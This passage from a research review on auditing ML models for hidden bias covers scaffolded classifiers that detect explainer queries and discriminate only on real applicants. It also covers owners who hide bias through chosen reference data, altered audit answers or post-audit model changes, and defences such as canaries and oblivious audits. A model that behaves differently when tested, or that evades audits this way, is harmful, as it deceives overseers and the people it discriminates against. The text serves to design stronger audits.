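| 0.2 | 70% | 40% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 25% | 10% |

Each cell gives the largest share of real applicants whom the owner can treat with bias without being caught. Differences down a column show the effect of better sampling, and differences across a row show how much the auditor gains by reading coefficients as well as rankings. At $D=0.2$, the owner has to treat 30% of applicants without bias to deceive an auditor who checks only which feature ranks first, but 75% to deceive one who would notice a coefficient one-twentieth of its true size.

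The threshold tests by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja showed this trade-off in practice, since the owner could evade gLIME only by sparing most defendants. The model spares people whose records the detector classifies as artificial, probably those with unusual combinations of characteristics, so the bias falls on more typical people. The trade-off deters only an owner who wants to discriminate widely, because one who is content to mistreat a tenth of applicants can use a very cautious detector.

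### Models that do not need to recognize queries

These limits apply only to models that have to tell queries from real inputs. Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, report models that evade conditional anomaly detection on four datasets without recognizing queries. A low CAD-Detect score is therefore evidence that a model doesn't switch rules between real and artificial inputs, but it isn't evidence that the model is fair or that its explanations are correct. Better sampling alone can't solve this problem, because it is meant to mislead a model's query detector, and these models don't have one.

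### What a convincing adaptive test would include

The test should begin with a written threat model that covers each kind of attacker knowledge separately. The weakest attacker would know only the explainer, and the strongest would have the trained generator, every threshold and the reference data. An auditor could learn from the results at each level which secrets are worth keeping. The designers should then freeze the defense and hand it to someone else to attack, since designers' own adaptive tests have a poor record. If they repair the defense afterwards, the attack has to start again.

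A useful early step is to give the attacker a perfect query detector, which is easy in an experiment because the researcher knows where each input came from. gLIME would fail this test completely because it works only when the detector makes mistakes. CAD-Detect should do better than usual, because a model with a perfect detector gives more answers that are inconsistent with its answers to similar inputs. A surrogate trained only on real records would be unaffected, since its training uses no artificial inputs.

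Researchers should next test realistic attackers, with detectors trained on the exact inputs that the explainer sends, including finished hybrids and pruned samples. They should try several types of classifier. At least one attacker should examine queries in batches, with and without mixing, and another should deceive only part of the time. A badly trained detector can make any defense look strong, so if an attack fails, the researchers should check that it works against the undefended explainer and then explain why it failed, as *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* advises.

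For every attacker, the results should show both how much bias remains on real cases and how often the explanations reveal it, because a single success rate doesn't show the trade-off between them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja propose counting separately the cases that the biased model decided. This helps because if the unbiased model decided a case, an explanation that leaves out race may be correct and shouldn't count as a failure of the defense.

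The models should also be harder to judge than the usual ones. At least one biased model should give race only a modest weight among legitimate features. The tests should include ordinary credit and risk models with no hidden rule, to measure false alarms. Both kinds of model should be tested on several random splits of the data to average out the large differences between runs.

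## What must an auditor have, and when do simpler tests suffice?

All the defenses require an auditor to have realistic records that the model's owner didn't choose, permission to send enough queries, and a way to set an alarm threshold without a model known to be honest. An auditor who lacks one of these may do better with a simpler test, and some of these tests don't use an explainer.

### Reference data the owner did not choose

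gLIME, gSHAP and KNN-CAD all depend on reference data, so an owner who supplies the records can influence the result without a query detector. Suppose a bank gives the auditor background data that contain only women. When SHAP explains the rejection of a woman, it replaces her gender with the same gender, so the output never moves and gender scores exactly zero. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give a similar example with two groups of people. Switching the reference data from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all of the credit from one feature to the other.

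Checking that the supplied data look representative is only a partial remedy. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied owners who pick the sample on which an auditor measures fairness. They measured fairness with the disparate impact ratio, which is the less favored group's rate of favorable decisions divided by the more favored group's. Many rules require this ratio to be at least 0.8. The researchers constructed samples with a better ratio than the full data and kept only those that passed seven statistical tests of representativeness.

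On three of seven datasets, the best undetected sample reached a ratio of 0.8 even when it contained a fifth of the records. In the bank account fraud data, the true ratio was 0.35, but an undetected sample of a tenth of the records had a ratio of 1. That sample had 2,000 records and the outcome had a frequency of about 1%, so changing a few records could shift the ratio a lot. On another dataset, the ratio rose only from 0.32 to 0.35 with a tenth of the records, and not at all with a fifth. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to choose the sample themselves, make it large and combine several tests.

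Independent data are also much less useful if the owner knows them. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove that an owner who knows which answers the auditor would accept as honest can always submit a set of answers that looks both honest and fair, if such a set exists. They conclude that auditors should not rely on public datasets, which would rule out COMPAS.

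Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja propose a legal duty to give inspectors access to training data, which would help them build realistic samples. But the model's owner knows that data too, so inspectors would still need to test the model on records the owner hasn't seen.

### What the queries cost

Explaining all 617 defendants in the COMPAS test set at LIME's usual 5,000 samples each takes

$$617\times 5{,}000=3{,}085{,}000\ \text{queries}.$$

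The table applies this to two invented rate limits and an invented fee of one cent per query. The second row uses the 29 explanations that would probably reveal a model that deceives in 90% of cases.

| Audit on COMPAS | Queries | Time at 10 per second | Time at 1,000 per day | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all 617 defendants | 3,085,000 | 3.6 days | 8.4 years | $30,850 |
| LIME, 29 defendants | 145,000 | 4 hours | 145 days | $1,450 |
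| CAD-Detect, with 617 reference records | about 1,600 | 3 minutes | 2 days | $16 |
| Decisions on 617 real records | 617 | 1 minute | under a day | $6 |

The fee is an obstacle for a journalist but hardly for a regulator. A daily limit is more serious because it would spread the queries over eight years, and the owner would probably replace the model several times in that period. Sending queries slowly to hide them among real applications causes the same problem. A regulator that wants full explanations therefore needs a right to unmetered access. An auditor without that right has to sample cases or use a test that needs fewer queries.

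### A threshold without an honest model

An auditor usually has one suspect model and no honest version to compare it with. For single answers, Carmichael and Scheirer instead score the model's answers to the reference records and set the cutoff at a chosen percentile of those scores. At the fifth percentile, about 5% of answers to real records fall below the cutoff. This doesn't calibrate the alarm for the whole model, because that calibration depends on how an honest model would answer perturbed samples.

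Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use labeled data instead. The auditor trains several models on the task and suspects the owner if the submitted answers have a higher error rate than the best of these models. This requires private records with known outcomes, which can take years to collect for loans or reoffending.

### What the EU AI Act lets authorities demand

Article 74 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for the authorities' tasks. These authorities are the national bodies that check whether products follow the rules. Their access may be remote, for example through a programming interface. This is close to what Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja proposed, and access to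 the full datasets also makes it harder for an owner to offer a flattering sample.

Source code is harder to get because an authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess the system. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the authority to first exhaust tests based on the data and documentation, or find them insufficient. Code could quickly expose scaffolding if the query detector is a separate component, but an owner could also train one neural network to imitate the whole scaffolded classifier, and that network's code would look ordinary.

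Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but most of the duties it would enforce do not yet apply. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as credit, recruitment and the administration of justice to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an authority that demanded a bank's training data today would probably face a legal challenge.

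The Act covers systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. In Soares (2026), *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warns that a hiring system launched before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely. The same rule gives a lender with something to hide a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

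These powers don't extend to journalists, academics or rejected applicants. Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the information and documentation they need for their work. Everyone else has to rely on queries and whatever records they can collect.

### Comparing decisions across groups

A scaffolded classifier is meant to discriminate against real people, so it has to stay biased on real cases. An auditor can therefore send it real records and compare how often each group gets a favorable decision. The classifier that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME on COMPAS would have failed this comparison, because it judged every real defendant by race.

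An auditor needs more records to detect a subtler bias. With 617 defendants split almost evenly between two groups, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 percentage points. With the 100 test applicants in German Credit, of whom about 31 are women, that threshold rises to about 21 points.

The comparison reveals a disparity but not its source. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 80 of the men and 40 of the women work full-time. Model A approves everyone who works full-time. Model B does not use working hours but requires higher savings from women, and it also approves 80 men and 40 women.

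| Applicants | Number | Model A approves | Model B approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, full-time | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Men, part-time | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Women, full-time | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Women, part-time | 60 | 0 | 24 |
| All men | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| All women | 100 | 40 | 40 |

Both models approve 80% of men and 40% of women, a disparate impact ratio of 0.5. These rates don't show that model B uses gender and model A doesn't. That distinction is not always legally necessary. Lafargue and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a hiring process because of its disparate impact, even though the process did not use the protected attribute. An auditor who has to establish which attributes a model uses needs a more detailed test than a comparison of approval rates.

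### Matching similar cases

The next step, still using only real inputs, is to compare men and women who are alike in other respects. Among applicants with the same working hours, model A treats men and women identically, while model B approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women in both working-hours groups.

The result depends on which features the auditor matches. Model A passes when the auditor matches on working hours, even if the bank chose that criterion because it excludes women. If the auditor had matched on education alone, model A would probably still show a gap. The auditor can't determine by testing the model whether working hours are a fair reason to refuse a loan, because that is a legal question.

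Close matches are also scarce. A table with 12 features and four bins per feature has almost 17 million possible combinations, but COMPAS has only 6,172 records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja reject a related method, which explains a case through similar training records, because realistic data are too sparse. An auditor can match on a few important features instead, but differences in the other features may then account for part of the gap.

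If no real match exists, the auditor can make one by changing only the gender in a real application and submitting both versions. The same test for race on the COMPAS test set would take 1,234 queries. If the decision changes, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the model uses the feature. An unchanged decision proves much less, because the altered copy is artificial. The copy will often look real, but an application from a woman whose relationship status is still "husband" would not. When two features always agree, as race and postcode did in the earlier two-feature example, every altered copy is impossible, and the owner can make the model answer it in any way.

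### Is an explainer needed at all?

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are of very little use when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The provider can choose the explanation algorithm, its settings, the reference data and the exact form of the model, and there is no uniquely correct explanation to check the result against. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. A bank choosing between two such models could deploy whichever had the more convenient explanations.

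They then consider an examiner who wants to verify the explanations. Even a basic check that the explanations relate to the model's decisions requires querying the model. An examiner who can query the model can also measure its fairness directly on reference data of her choice, so the explanations are redundant.

This argument is convincing when the owner supplies the explanations. But most defenses against scaffolding assume that the auditor runs the explainer, and running it is then a direct test of the model. Bordt and colleagues concede that an examiner's tests might resemble explanation algorithms, but they think it matters only that the examiner designs and runs them. An explainer can also reveal features that no one suspected, whereas a comparison of groups covers only the groups the auditor thought to compare. In the newsgroup classifier, for example, LIME drew attention to the word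 "Posting", which no one had suspected.

The reply doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the auditor's choice between interventional and conditional values also affects which feature ranks first, and the owner can dispute that choice in court. It therefore makes sense to compare outcomes first, use an explainer to find features worth investigating, and confirm any finding with matched cases. If the only question is whether a known group fares worse, the auditor can skip the explainer.

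### When the owner knows about the audit

Real records defeat a query detector, but they don't help if the owner recognizes the audit in some other way. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

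An owner who knows the audit records needs to change very few answers. If $d$ is the gap between two groups' approval rates, $\varepsilon$ the largest gap the auditor accepts, and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smaller group, hiding the excess takes at least

$$m=\lceil(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}\rceil$$

changed answers. In an audit of 400 people in two equal groups, two changes are enough to hide an excess of one percentage point.

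The auditor can catch such changes with canaries, which are records whose ordinary answers the auditor already knows, for example because someone submitted them through the public service. If the owner changes $m$ of $n$ answers and fails to recognize a canary with probability $q$, then $k$ canaries expose the owner with probability $1-(1-qm/n)^k$. With $q=0.8$, five canaries would expose an owner 92% of the time if the owner switched to a harmless model that gave different answers half the time. A few changes are harder to catch. Hiding half of the racial gap in an ordinary COMPAS model took 39 changes among 1,389 answers, and with the same $q$, 50 canaries would expose them 68% of the time.

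Godinot and colleagues try to raise that figure by hiding the audit set. The owner first labels a larger set of records and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves some of those answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides the auditor's selection from the owner. On COMPAS, with 2,778 records in the larger set, they calculate that the owner would have to change 156 answers and that 50 canaries would expose the changes 90% of the time.

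The improvement depends on how sure the owner wants to be of passing. The 156 changes remove the whole gap. Reducing the gap only to the limit would take about 78 changes, which is the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit and carries the same 68% risk of exposure. But the owner would then pass only about half the time, because the gap in a random sample is as likely to be above the limit as below it.

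Labeled outcomes are a weaker check than canaries. In experiments with census data and photographs, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. With more audit records, the hidden gap shrank to zero for the easiest task, recognizing a smile, but not for the others. Reoffending is much harder to predict than a smile is to recognize. In experiments by Godinot and colleagues, their COMPAS model was right only 67% of the time, and changing 39 answers could raise its error rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

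A company can also pass the audit honestly and then change the model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much bias the company can add if it has to keep the model's answers the same only on the audited records. Suppose a model approves half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women. The company would create the largest gap in approval rates by approving the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 500 approved women. If the auditor checks 400 of those 1,000 people, the company can still change the other 600 decisions and create a gap of 60 percentage points. This is a worst case, since a real model can't always change each answer independently, and the gaps in their experiments were smaller. Larger audits reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

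Auditors can continue to collect decisions after the audit. Applicants who share their applications and the decisions they received provide real cases that the model answered in normal use. Collecting these cases requires no queries, and auditors can use them to compare groups and as canaries in the next audit. Rejected applicants may be more likely to volunteer, however, so the auditor should invite a random sample of applicants.
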